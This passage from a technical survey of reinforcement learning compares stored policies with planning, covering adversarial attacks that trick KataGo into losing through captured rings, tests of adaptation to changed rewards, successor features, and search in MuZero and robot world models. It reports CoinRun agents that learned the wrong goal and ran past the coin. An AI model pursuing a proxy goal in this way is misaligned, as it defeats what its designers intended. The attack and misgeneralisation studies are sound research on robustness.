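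The docking task shows how much the choice of comparison planner can matter. The agent can request a more precise position reading, which adds to its cost and is worthwhile only if the agent will act on it. A planner that optimises a fixed sequence of thrusts sees no benefit in the reading and never requests it, even though it replans at every step. Its average cost with regular noise is 4.57, more than five times that of the corrected policy. The amortised policy would have seemed to beat per-decision optimisation easily if this had been the only planner tested.

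The corrected policies take 1.4 to 6 microseconds to choose an action, and the feedback planner takes 0.7 to 2.7 seconds. Huh warns against dividing one time by the other, because the policies run as compiled code on a processor core and the planners run as general-purpose research code, partly on different hardware. For the simpler docking planner, a dedicated solver cut the time from 93 milliseconds to 0.83, a factor of 112, with almost the same control performance. The times also exclude the belief update, which both kinds of agent need.

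Huh numerically calculated a nearly optimal policy for a one-dimensional version of docking to see where the loss arose. The correction closed 54 per cent of the gap between the original policy and this near-optimum. The corrected actions at the last decision were almost optimal, but fitting a function to them lost some precision. Using the exact thrust at that step instead of the stored one lowered the total cost, while a second backward sweep gave no reliable improvement.

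## Testing the policy on unfamiliar states and changed goals

A policy's average gap depends on which states the test samples. Suppose the gap is 0.01 in 99 per cent of states and 5 in the remaining 1 per cent. The average is 0.06, and the rare group accounts for 83 per cent of it. A test on 100 randomly drawn states has a 37 per cent chance of including no rare state, in which case the measured average is 0.01. If conditions change so that the rare group makes up 20 per cent of the states the agent meets, the average rises to about 1, although the gap in each state is unchanged. An opponent who can steer every game into the rare group raises the average to 5.

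### New states, new dynamics and new rewards

The parcel robot's stored policy delivers on a high battery and charges on a low one, and is worth 25 from the high state and 20 from the low state. Suppose an engineer changes the dynamics by fitting a reserve cell, so that a delivery on a low battery always succeeds and leaves the battery low. Always delivering now earns 7 at every step and is worth 35 from either state. A planner with a correct model immediately switches to always delivering, while the stored policy is still worth only 25 and 20. A planner with the old model also keeps charging on a low battery. Neither the stored policy nor the planner with the old model would discover the reserve cell by acting, because neither ever tries a delivery on a low battery.

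Suppose instead that the battery is unchanged, but the penalty for a breakdown falls from 5 to 1. Always delivering is again the best policy, worth 27 from the high state and 23 from the low one. The stored policy still earns 25 and 20, and so does a planner that uses the old reward.

| | Stored policy | Planner with a correct model | Planner with a stale or untested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New states, same rules | Extrapolates from its training states | Computes an answer, within the limits of its search budget and any learned values it uses | Plans on predictions that may be wrong where the model had no data |
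| Changed dynamics | Repeats its old choices until retrained | Adapts at the next decision | Optimises for the old dynamics |
| Changed rewards | Pursues the old reward, unless the goal is one of its inputs | Adapts at the next decision | Pursues the old reward |

A designer who expects the goal to change can make the goal an input to the policy and train it on many goals. The policy then amortises over goals as well as states, and it extrapolates when given a goal outside the training mixture.

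### Attacks on Go programs

Go is a good test of new states because the rules never change and a program's search uses an exact simulator. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which was trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. Even without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights, and the adversary's tree search used that network to predict KataGo's replies.

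Their first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games, after training with 0.13 per cent of KataGo's computation. It lured KataGo into passing early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. A hard-coded rule against premature passing stopped this attack completely. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program, using 14 per cent of KataGo's training computation. This one induces KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. It also beats KataGo without the patch:

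| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

The last two rates are uncertain by more than ten percentage points either way, but even the lowest plausible figure is a bad result for KataGo. It already plays much better than the best human with 4,096 simulations, and ten million simulations take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human amateurs.

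KataGo's estimate of its winning chance typically stays above 99 per cent for most of a lost game, and often collapses just one move before the capture. This suggests why search does so little to correct the error. If the value network wrongly rates the ring as safe, thousands of simulations average the same error, and few simulations explore a rescue to which the policy network assigns a low probability. More search helps when some lines extend as far as the capture, and Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately with more search.

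Two other superhuman programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won over 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

### Attempts to defend them

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a ring was forming. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a new network that used only 32 simulations per move. But after more training against the new network, the adversary won 47 per cent of games even when KataGo used 4,096 simulations per move.

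Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested a later network from this programme and two other defences. For the first of these, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, because convolutional layers combine information locally and might have learned a rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. They trained a new attack against each defended program, which then played with 65,536 simulations per move.

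| Defence | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Transformer network | 78% |

All three successful attacks again used rings, which varied in size and in the stones inside. People find the variants about equally easy to handle, but a network that had learned to resist one was often vulnerable to the next. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that used no ring and won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 simulations.

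Search was much more effective against some attacks than others. One adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, beat the program from the nine-round defence in 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never explore such positions. They did not test training against a varied population of opponents. A designer who wants to know a policy's worst case should train a new attack against the finished policy, since resistance to the attacks used in training is comparatively easy to achieve.

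An adversary can also harm agents by removing some of their available actions, which *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tests on self-play agents in small games. In variants of Leduc poker, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a game with 50 states to 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with longer training.

### Reward devaluation and habits

Psychologists developed a test for changed rewards in the early 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then removes the lever and makes the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness. When the lever is returned, pressing it produces no food, so the rat cannot learn by pressing that the lever now leads to bad food. After moderate training, these rats press less than rats whose food is still attractive, but after extended training they often press about as much.

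Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*, explain both results with two controllers. One searches a tree of predicted outcomes, so it uses the food's new value. The other stores a value for each action and updates it only after taking the action and experiencing the result. In their model, the controller with the less uncertain estimate chooses the action. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so it usually controls behaviour early in training. With enough training, the stored values become more precise than tree search, which keeps making errors because it has to approximate a long calculation, and habits take over. This arbitration makes sense while the world stays the same, but after the food's value changes, the stored value's low uncertainty still reflects experience from before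 the change.

### Testing artificial agents in the same way

van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, built a comparable test for reinforcement-learning agents, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). The environment has two end points. Reaching T1 earns 4 and reaching T2 earns 2, so from most states the best policy heads for T1. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains in the whole environment until its learning has converged.
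2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now trains only in a small zone around T1 that it cannot leave, so it can observe the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent trains in the whole environment again, and the experimenters measure how much training it needs before it reliably goes to T2 from the middle.

An agent that plans well with an accurate model needs no extra training in the third phase. The *LoCA regret* adds up the shortfall in its success rate over that phase, in training steps. In a small grid world with tables for all estimates, the results were:

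| Agent | LoCA regret (thousands of steps) |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 39.5 |
| Sarsa(λ), no model | 14.9 |
| One-step model, full replanning | 0 |
| One-step model, updating only the current state's value | 1.7 |
| Five-step model, updating only the current state's value | 34.8 |

The five-step model does badly because it predicts where the agent will be in five steps if it keeps following its current policy. For states outside the zone, it still predicts that the agent will walk to T1. In a test with a simulated car that has to climb a hill, MuZero had a regret of 2.2 at its best setting, compared with 7.3 for Sarsa(λ). Increasing its search from 50 to 100 simulations per step made no substantial difference, so a lack of search was probably not the main problem.

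In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test by checking whether the agent reaches near-optimal reward across the whole environment during the second phase. They tested PlaNet, which searches over action sequences when it acts, and DreamerV2, which trains a policy inside a learned model. Both failed, so the timing of planning could not have been the only cause of failure.

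The failures came from the learned models. Both agents train their model on a *replay buffer*, a store of past transitions. When Wan and colleagues kept the old data, the model still predicted too high a reward at T1. When they cleared the buffer after the reward changed, the model learned the new reward at T1 but lost its correct predictions everywhere else, because neural networks tend to forget what they no longer train on.

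Outdated predictions can also make a planner perform worse than an agent with no model. In the grid world, Sarsa(λ) kept walking to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while two of the model-based agents mostly moved back and forth between the end points and earned nothing.

As a remedy, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, proposed a buffer that responds to each new transition by discarding the oldest ones from nearby states only. New data at T1 therefore replace the old data there and leave the rest unchanged. To determine which states are nearby, the method trains a network to place states close together if one action separates them. The researchers report that PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapt substantially better with this buffer. However, the network learns from random behaviour at the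 start of training, which may not cover an environment that is hard to explore.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) confirms that ordinary PlaNet and Dreamer agents fail the second phase. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes that an agent that has a model and searches with it will not necessarily revise the right predictions and keep the others. It also notes that the test is narrow, since only one local reward changes and the environment resets after every episode.

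### Transfer between tasks

*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022), described earlier, also tests transfer, but it changes the reward only in its simplest experiment. In that experiment, the agents store everything in tables and start with deliberately misleading models, and the goal moves after 25 episodes. Both before and after the move, the decision-time planner does better at first and the background planner then overtakes it. The decision-time planner makes only one round of improvements to a fixed policy, so it loses less when the model is misleading and gains less when the model is accurate.

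In the experiments with neural networks, the test tasks differ from the training tasks in what the agent observes, but the reward rule stays the same. The decision-time planner did significantly better on new grids at every level of difficulty. When the agents could continue learning, the background planner adapted more slowly. Alver and Precup attribute this to its old model, which generated experience that resembled the old tasks. These experiments support planning at decision time in new states, but they don't test how well a neural planner performs when the goal changes.

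Planning on the spot introduces its own errors in unfamiliar states. Some planners use a generative model to propose intermediate target states, and Zhao reports that most of these planners accept unreachable targets. Adding a network that estimates whether each target is feasible significantly improved several kinds of planner.

### Updating the model while the agent acts

Several papers from 2026 adapt the model during use, including *AdaJEPA*, which tests this on a planner that pushes objects into position. Updating the model raised the planner's success rate from 50 per cent to as much as 88 per cent on a shape seen in training, and from 20 per cent to as much as 51 per cent on a new shape. Even at best, about half of the attempts on the new shape still failed, so adaptation only partly made up for the unfamiliar shape.

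Adaptation can be amortised too. Palafox and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Amortized Low-Rank Adaptation for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a network that takes a few recent transitions and outputs a small correction to the world model's weights. With only seconds of test data, this method outperformed adaptation by gradient steps. However, the test environments come from the same family as the training ones, so this method also depends on a training mixture that covers the change. *Library of Hands* (2026) keeps the world model frozen and learns small corrections for changes to a robot's hands. This more than doubled the success rate when the hands changed and later changed back, but lowered it by 0.6 percentage points when they stayed the same.

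An agent that must also retrain its policy needs more experience. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), a model car took about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real vehicle and 10,000 to adapt to a single change in the real car's dynamics.

The agent also has to notice the change. *Changepoint-Aware World Models* (2026) detects it from a rise in the model's prediction error, then discards old transitions. This method can only detect changes in parts of the environment that the agent visits, so it would not help the parcel robot find its reserve cell. Discarding old data is also not always right. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that how much to keep depends on both the size of the change and how well a transition's age indicates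 how outdated it is. If a robot alternates between two payloads, an old transition may describe the present load better than a recent one.

### Storing outcomes separately from rewards

An agent can precompute what its actions lead to and leave the rewards open. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of *features* φ, so that r = w·φ. The *successor features* of an action are the expected discounted totals of those features when the agent takes the action and then follows policy π:

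$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t\right], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = w\cdot\psi^{\pi}(s,a).$$

If the weights change, the agent recalculates every action value by multiplication, with no search or retraining. For the parcel robot, the features are completed deliveries, worth 7 each, and breakdowns, which cost 5. These are the successor features on a low battery, if the robot follows its old policy after the first action:

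| | Deliveries | Breakdowns | Value at cost 5 | Value at cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2.86 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Deliver | 3.07 | 0.5 | 19 | 21 |

When the penalty for a breakdown falls to 1, the robot calculates 7 × 3.07 − 1 × 0.5 = 21 for delivering and switches to it. The true value of always delivering is 23. The calculated value is lower because the stored features are based on the robot going back to charging on a low battery afterwards. Barreto and colleagues, who introduced successor features in 2017, proved that if an agent has exact features and picks the action with the highest calculated value, it does at least as well as it did under its old policy.

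An agent that uses successor features may still miss the best new policy because its stored predictions depend on the old one, which is also why the five-step model failed the LoCA test. If the old policy never collected something that has since become valuable, the predictions include none of it, and the agent passes it by. Storing predictions for several different policies makes this less likely. Successor features also become wrong when the dynamics change, and they cannot express a reward for something the designer left out of the features.

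### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its skills in new states but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on. Langosco and colleagues demonstrate this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, and the agent was rewarded only for collecting it. The levels varied in every other way, so the agent could not memorise a route. The researchers then tested the agent on new levels with the coin in random places.

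When the coin was moved away from the right-hand end, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to that end, often passing the coin on the way. Collecting the coin and running to the end had earned the same reward in every training level, so even a zero gap on all the training states would not have shown which goal the policy had learned. The agent ignored the coin less often when it was trained with the coin elsewhere in a small share of the levels.

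The reward rule never changed in this experiment, so a planner with the true reward function and an accurate simulator would have gone for the coin. A planner that learned its reward model from the same training levels might not have, because those levels are equally consistent with a reward for reaching the end wall. If it had learned that reward instead, more search would only have made it better at reaching the wall. A designer can test for this by listing what always accompanied the reward in training and separating each of those things from the reward in turn. Recording survival and progress separately from the reward helps distinguish an agent that cannot reach the coin from one that runs past it, since both would score low.

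## Adding search when the agent acts

If its reward and model are right, an agent can use search to correct some of its networks' errors when it acts. The gain varies widely between tasks. In chess, search raised the ratings of two programs by more than 500 Elo points. In several video games and simulated robot tasks, the same kind of search adds only a few per cent, and some agents do worse with it.

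### How lookahead shrinks an error in the values

By the earlier bound, an agent loses at most 2γε/(1 − γ) if it looks one step ahead with an exact model and then relies on value estimates that are within ε of the truth. Suppose it instead searches every sequence of actions h steps deep and applies the estimates only to the states at the bottom. One step above the bottom, the search computes the best r + γV̂(s′). The reward is exact and the discount multiplies the estimate, so the error there is at most γε. One step higher it is at most γ²ε. The states immediately after the agent's present action have h − 1 steps below them, so their computed values are within γʰ⁻¹ε of the truth. Putting that in place of ε in the one-step bound gives

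$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\gamma^{h}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

For γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound falls slowly:

| Steps of lookahead | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98 |
| 10 | 1.81 |
| 100 | 0.73 |

Halving the one-step bound takes about 70 steps of lookahead. Even with two actions and no randomness, a 100-step search would have to compare about 10³⁰ sequences, so real programs search selectively and lose the guarantee. Lookahead shrinks the bound much faster when future rewards are discounted more heavily. At the parcel robot's γ = 0.8, ten steps reduce it to 13 per cent of its one-step value.

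One extra step of search can also remove a mistake completely. In the earlier example, equal and opposite errors of more than 1.25 in the two states' values made the parcel robot deliver on a low battery. If the robot looks two steps ahead, the errors cancel and it recomputes the value of the high state as 7 + 0.8 × 22.5 = 25. Charging is then worth 0.8 × 25 = 20 and delivering at most 19, so the robot charges however large the errors are.

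### Lookahead as a step of Newton's method

Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, explains why one step of lookahead can do much better than the bound suggests. He divides an agent into off-line training, which produces the value estimate, and on-line play, which looks ahead from it. Newton's method, a standard way to solve a curved equation, connects the two. It replaces the curve with its tangent at the current guess and takes the solution of the resulting straight-line equation as the next guess.

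The optimal values satisfy the nonlinear equation V(s) = max E[r + γV(s′)], where the maximum is over actions. Fixing the policy removes the maximum and makes the equation linear. The policy that looks one step ahead using the estimate V̂ picks the actions that attain the maximum at V̂, so its linear equation is the tangent there. The solution of that linear equation is the policy's actual return. An agent that looks one step ahead from a trained estimate therefore earns what one Newton step from that estimate would give, without solving any equation itself.

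For example, suppose the parcel robot starts with an estimate of zero for both states. With one step of lookahead, it always delivers, which is worth 23 on a high battery and 17 on a low one. Another step of lookahead, using those values, makes it charge on a low battery, which gives the optimal values of 25 and 20. Ordinary repeated updates to the estimates multiply the error by about 0.8 each round, so they take 25 rounds to come within 0.1 of the optimum.

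Close to the solution, the error after a Newton step is roughly proportional to the square of the error before it. For example, a controller might have to hold a deviation x near zero, where x′ = 2x + u and each step costs x² + u². The lowest possible total cost is Kx² with K = 4.236. If training produces an estimate of K that is 1 too low, the controller that looks one step ahead has a true K only 0.055 above the optimum. If the estimate is 0.1 too low, the excess is 0.00034, so a tenfold reduction in the training error reduces the excess about 160-fold.

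In control problems, the most important condition for this account is that the lookahead policy must be *stable*, which Bertsekas defines as having a finite total cost from every state. If the controller's estimate of K is 0.5, it corrects too weakly, the deviation grows by a third at every step, and the total cost is infinite. Longer lookahead widens the range of estimates that work. Two steps of lookahead from 0.5 are equivalent to one step from 2.33, which gives a stable controller. Bertsekas also gives a sufficient condition for stability: one round of updating never raises the estimated cost of any state. The true cost of any stable policy meets this condition, which is why he considers *rollout* so reliable. Rollout values states by simulating a known stable policy, although the simulations can take a long time. He adds that this discussion may not be meaningful for games or for problems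 with a discount factor below 1.

Extra depth adds steps that each shrink the error by the factor γ. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that h − 1 of the steps in an h-step search are of this kind, and only the last, the final choice of action, is a Newton step. The account also assumes an exact model and a search that considers every action, and Monte Carlo tree search with a learned model meets neither assumption.

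### What search contributed to MuZero

Bertsekas notes that AlphaZero does not play its policy network's moves directly, because they are too inaccurate, and he reports a belief that long lookahead contributes most to the strength of such chess programs. The most thorough test of this kind of claim outside chess is *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020). MuZero uses search to compute the targets for its policy network, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions after training. Hamrick and colleagues switched these uses on and off in eight tasks. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is the level of an untrained network and 100 is the level of the full program.

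| Uses of deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of lookahead for training targets) | 46.7 |
| Training targets | 68.5 |
| Choosing actions in training | 66.7 |
| Both of these | 90.3 |
| Both, and choosing actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit therefore came from search during training, which gave the network better targets and data. Search after training contributed very unevenly. The next table gives the raw scores of agents that trained with search for both purposes.

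| Task | Acting without search | Acting with search | Share of full score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 203 | 620 | 33% |
| Go on a 9×9 board (games won) | 40% | 72% | 56% |
| Humanoid (standing) | 692 | 788 | 88% |
| Sokoban (levels solved) | 85% | 97% | 88% |
| Ms. Pacman | 41,960 | 45,347 | 93% |
| Cheetah (running) | 840 | 886 | 95% |
| Minipacman (a small maze game) | 300 | 310 | 97% |
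| Hero (a mine-rescue video game) | 29,970 | 29,917 | 100% |

In a further test on the seven tasks other than Go, trained agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher with search than without it. The agents had used 10 to 50 simulations per decision in training. When Hamrick and colleagues raised this to 625, the median score fell to 4.7 points below the agents' normal level. Scores still improved slightly on Acrobot and Sokoban but fell on Minipacman.

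Replacing the learned model with the real simulator made extra search safer but not much more useful, with a median gain of about 2 points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pacman, an exception, but the simulator also contains information the player can't see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible.

Changing the search method had a much larger effect. Breadth-first search tries every action at one depth before going deeper. In this experiment, it ignored the policy network and took the action with the highest value. Performance collapsed with any amount of breadth-first search, even with the real simulator. Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to value each action once and take the best. An agent that did this played substantially worse than one that only followed its policy network.

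Hamrick and colleagues also tested whether search helps in unfamiliar mazes. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones of the same type or a different design. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and performance dropped sharply beyond that. With the real simulator, the gains were larger, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, and the decline began only at 3,125 simulations. But the scores levelled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the test mazes, so even with an accurate model, search made up for only some of the missing training.

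### Why Go and Acrobot gained so much

In Go, a good move depends on the opponent's replies, and a network has to cover a vast number of positions that differ in small but decisive ways. Search can check the replies in the current position. Results from the training experiments fit this explanation. Balancing exploration carefully below the first move mattered only in Go, and scores rose more consistently with tree depth in Go than in any other task.

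Acrobot gives a reward only when the pendulum is upright, and the motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent needs a long sequence of well-timed swings. A policy network that is slightly wrong at each step may never complete the sequence. When the agent used search only to compute training targets, not to choose actions, it scored no better on Acrobot than an untrained network.

The comparison may overstate Acrobot's gain from lookahead. The agent without search samples an action at random from its network's probabilities. The agent with search samples from the visit counts raised to the power 1/T, and T falls by 5 per cent every 5,000 training steps. After Acrobot's five million steps, T is practically zero, so the agent with search always takes the most visited action. One random torque can topple a balanced pendulum, so avoiding random torques would help even without lookahead.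 The effect is probably limited, because the network trains towards the same sharpened probabilities, and Cheetah and Humanoid kept most of their scores under the same schedule.

Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular benchmarks do not fully test sophisticated reasoning, which would explain why search adds so little in most of them and so much in chess. This explanation is partly right, since limiting the search to two steps during training still gave reasonable results, even in Sokoban and Go, and agents did better in Minipacman with shallow trees than with deep ones. But three other things make the contrast between chess and these benchmarks look sharper than it is.

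The measured benefit of search depends partly on the scale used. Without search, the Sokoban agent keeps 88 per cent of its score but fails 15 per cent of levels instead of 3, five times as many. In Go, the rise from 40 to 72 per cent of games won equals about 230 Elo points by the usual formula, a large gain for 150 simulations per move. Chess ratings also have no ceiling, and a single blunder can lose the game, whereas an agent that runs slightly less well still collects most of its reward.

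The policy networks in these tests had also already learned from the results of search. Agents trained with search scored 90.3 without searching when they acted, while agents that never used deep search scored 46.7. A small gain from adding search after training can therefore mean that amortisation succeeded, rather than that the task never needed planning.

The difficulty of the instances also matters. On the larger Sokoban tasks described earlier, a conventional planner solved far more than a learned policy did. The MuZero results therefore show that the levels MuZero was tested on need little planning once a network has trained with search, but they are much weaker evidence about Sokoban in general.

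### How search makes decisions worse

The most familiar cause is an inaccurate model. Suppose each simulated step can add an error of up to δ to the computed value. The same reasoning as before then gives

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left[\gamma^{h}\varepsilon + \delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{h}}{1-\gamma}\right].$$

Looking further ahead shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Extra depth lowers the total only if δ is less than (1 − γ)ε. At γ = 0.99, one step of the model has to be more than a hundred times as accurate as the value network. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the bound rises from 2.18 at one step to 3.72 at ten and 13.4 at a hundred. This is again a worst case, but it matches the pattern in Minipacman, where search helped up to a point and then did harm. The harm began much later with the real simulator.

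Breadth-first search also failed with the real simulator, so model error cannot explain the failure. Hamrick and colleagues attribute it to the value network, which trains mostly on states that the policy reaches and can be badly wrong about the results of actions the policy avoids. Breadth-first search estimates the value of all those actions too, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Monte Carlo tree search harms performance less because the policy network directs most simulations towards familiar actions.

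Search tends to select actions whose values are overestimated, just as an actor trained against a critic does, and the problem grows with the number of candidates. In the earlier example, the highest of ten estimates was on average 1.5 too high. With 1,000 candidates, it would be 3.2 too high.

Smith and Wellman (2023), in *Co-Learning Empirical Games and World Models*, report a clear case of search with a value network that had not been prepared for it. Their agent picks apples in an orchard that it shares with another player, and apples regrow more slowly where few are left. The agent could use a learned model to compare three actions one step ahead. It could also start training on experience generated by the model before it played the real game.

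| | No search | One-step search |
|---|---|---|
| Real experience only | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Model-generated experience first | 31.2 | 44.1 |

Search lowered the final return by 13 in one case and raised it by 13 in the other. Smith and Wellman suggest that the early training taught the value network about the states that the model predicts, which are the states it has to value during search. These agents also used search while learning, so the low score includes the effect of worse training data. Each average comes from five runs, and the figure of 10.0 has an uncertainty of 7.6. With a much poorer world model, search after the same early training gave a return of 21.0, less than the 26.1 from early training without search.

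Search can also fail because the values describe a different policy from the one that acts. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) compares two agents for continuous control that learn similar models. TD-MPC2 searches three steps ahead at each decision. MR.Q normally acts directly from its policy network, and learns a model only to give its other networks a more useful description of the state. The paper removes the search from TD-MPC2 and adds the same search to MR.Q. On a standard set of simulated robots, search helped TD-MPC2 on nearly every task and consistently harmed MR.Q, although their models were about equally accurate.

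Their explanation is that when such agents learn values, the training target assumes that the policy network will choose the next action, while in the environment the search chooses it. The data then contain few examples of the actions whose values the targets use, so errors in those values go uncorrected. The maximisation turns these errors into overestimates. To correct this, Chang and colleagues train several value networks and use the lowest of their estimates, which extends the two-critic method described earlier. With this change, search became useful to MR.Q. The resulting agent improved on leading methods with and without search across more than 50 tasks, with the same settings for all of them. For these agents, correcting overestimation mattered more than making the model more accurate.

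Even a perfect model and perfect values are not always enough. Chang and colleagues describe a chain of states in which one of A actions moves the agent forward and every other action leads to a dead end worth nothing. A planner that tries m random sequences of n actions finds a worthwhile one with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^{n}}\right)^{m}.$$

With 10 possible actions at each step and 1,000 random samples, the probability that the samples include the best sequence is 63 per cent for sequences of three actions and one in ten million for sequences of ten. An agent that compared the values one step ahead would choose correctly every time. Practical planners draw many of their candidates from a policy network, which makes them less likely to miss the best sequence, but they can still miss it when the policy is poor.

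A designer can tell these failures apart fairly cheaply:

| Cause | Symptom | Check or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate model | More search helps at first, then harms | Replace the model with a real simulator, if there is one |
| Wrong values for unusual actions | Search that ignores the policy network does far worse, even with a simulator | Guide the search with the policy; train the values on states the search visits |
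| Values learned for a different policy | Predicted returns exceed actual returns when search chooses the actions | Use the lowest of several value estimates |
| Too few samples for the length of plan | Long plans fail although the model and values are good | Shorten the plans or draw candidates from the policy |

### Planning with a robot's world model

*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares two uses of one world model on a real robot arm. Given a series of arm movements, the model, WEAVER, predicts how the scene will develop in two camera views and how much progress the robot will have made on its task. The arm's ordinary policy is π0.5, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into a short series of movements. The five test tasks included stacking bowls, putting a towel in a basket and pouring coffee beans.

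To plan while acting, the robot samples four 12-step action sequences from the policy, predicts the outcome of each with WEAVER, and carries out the one with the best predicted result. This raised the average success rate by 14 or 15 per cent (the paper gives both figures), and by up to 20 per cent on a single task. The gain was larger where the policy was weaker.

Jain and colleagues also used WEAVER to improve the policy in advance. They simulated many series of movements from the policy, kept 1,000 good segments per task, and fine-tuned the policy on them. Success rose by 38 per cent, with no further practice on the real robot. Fine-tuning on real data did only 4 per cent better, and a mixture of real and simulated data beat real data alone by 11 per cent.

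Jain and colleagues attribute the smaller gain from planning to the time limit, which lets the robot look only one short series ahead. Fine-tuning can simulate several series in a row and take as long as it needs. Planning also can't help when all four candidates are bad, whereas fine-tuning changes which movements the policy proposes. As in the MuZero experiments, the model helped more during training than when the agent acted. But planning started from the original policy, so the comparison doesn't measure how much planning would add to a fine-tuned one. With 20 trials per task, the differences between individual tasks are also uncertain.

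### Training on a single problem

Search normally leaves the policy's weights alone. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, instead continue to train a language model on the one problem it has to solve. This reverses amortisation, because the training cost buys a single answer and nobody needs the trained policy afterwards. Their method, TTT-Discover, works as follows:

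1. Choose eight promising earlier solutions, starting from a trivial or random one.
2. Have the model write 64 attempts to improve each.
3. Score all 512 attempts by running them.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.
5. Repeat for 50 rounds and return the best solution from any round.

The scoring rule in step 4 favours rare successes over a good average. It maximises

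$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta R}\right],$$

where R is the score of an attempt and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. Suppose one approach always scores 1, and another scores 2 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Their averages are 1 and 0.2, so ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the safe approach. With β = 5 the objective is 5 for the safe approach and 7.7 for the risky one. A single score of 2 is all that the user needs, so the risky approach really is better here. The choice of earlier solutions in step 1 follows the same principle. It uses a rule like the one in Monte Carlo tree search, but with the best result from each starting point in place of the average.

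Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, at about $500 per problem. They compared the result with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without further training. The goal in the mathematical problems is to find a function that proves the tightest possible bound, and the goal in the kernel problems is to write the fastest program for an operation on a graphics processor.

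| Problem | Best of 25,600, no training | Trained on the problem | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380906 | 0.380876 | 0.380924 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower) | 1.51004 | 1.50287 | 1.50314 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.9344 | 0.9591 | 0.9610 |
| TriMul kernel on an H100 (microseconds) | 5,390 | 1,161 | 1,371 |
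| MLA kernel on an MI300X (microseconds) | 2,286 | 1,669 | 1,654 |

Training beat independent sampling on all five problems, and its program for the TriMul kernel ran more than four times as fast. Training set no record on the second inequality or the MLA kernel, and it only matched the best known arrangements in a circle-packing problem.

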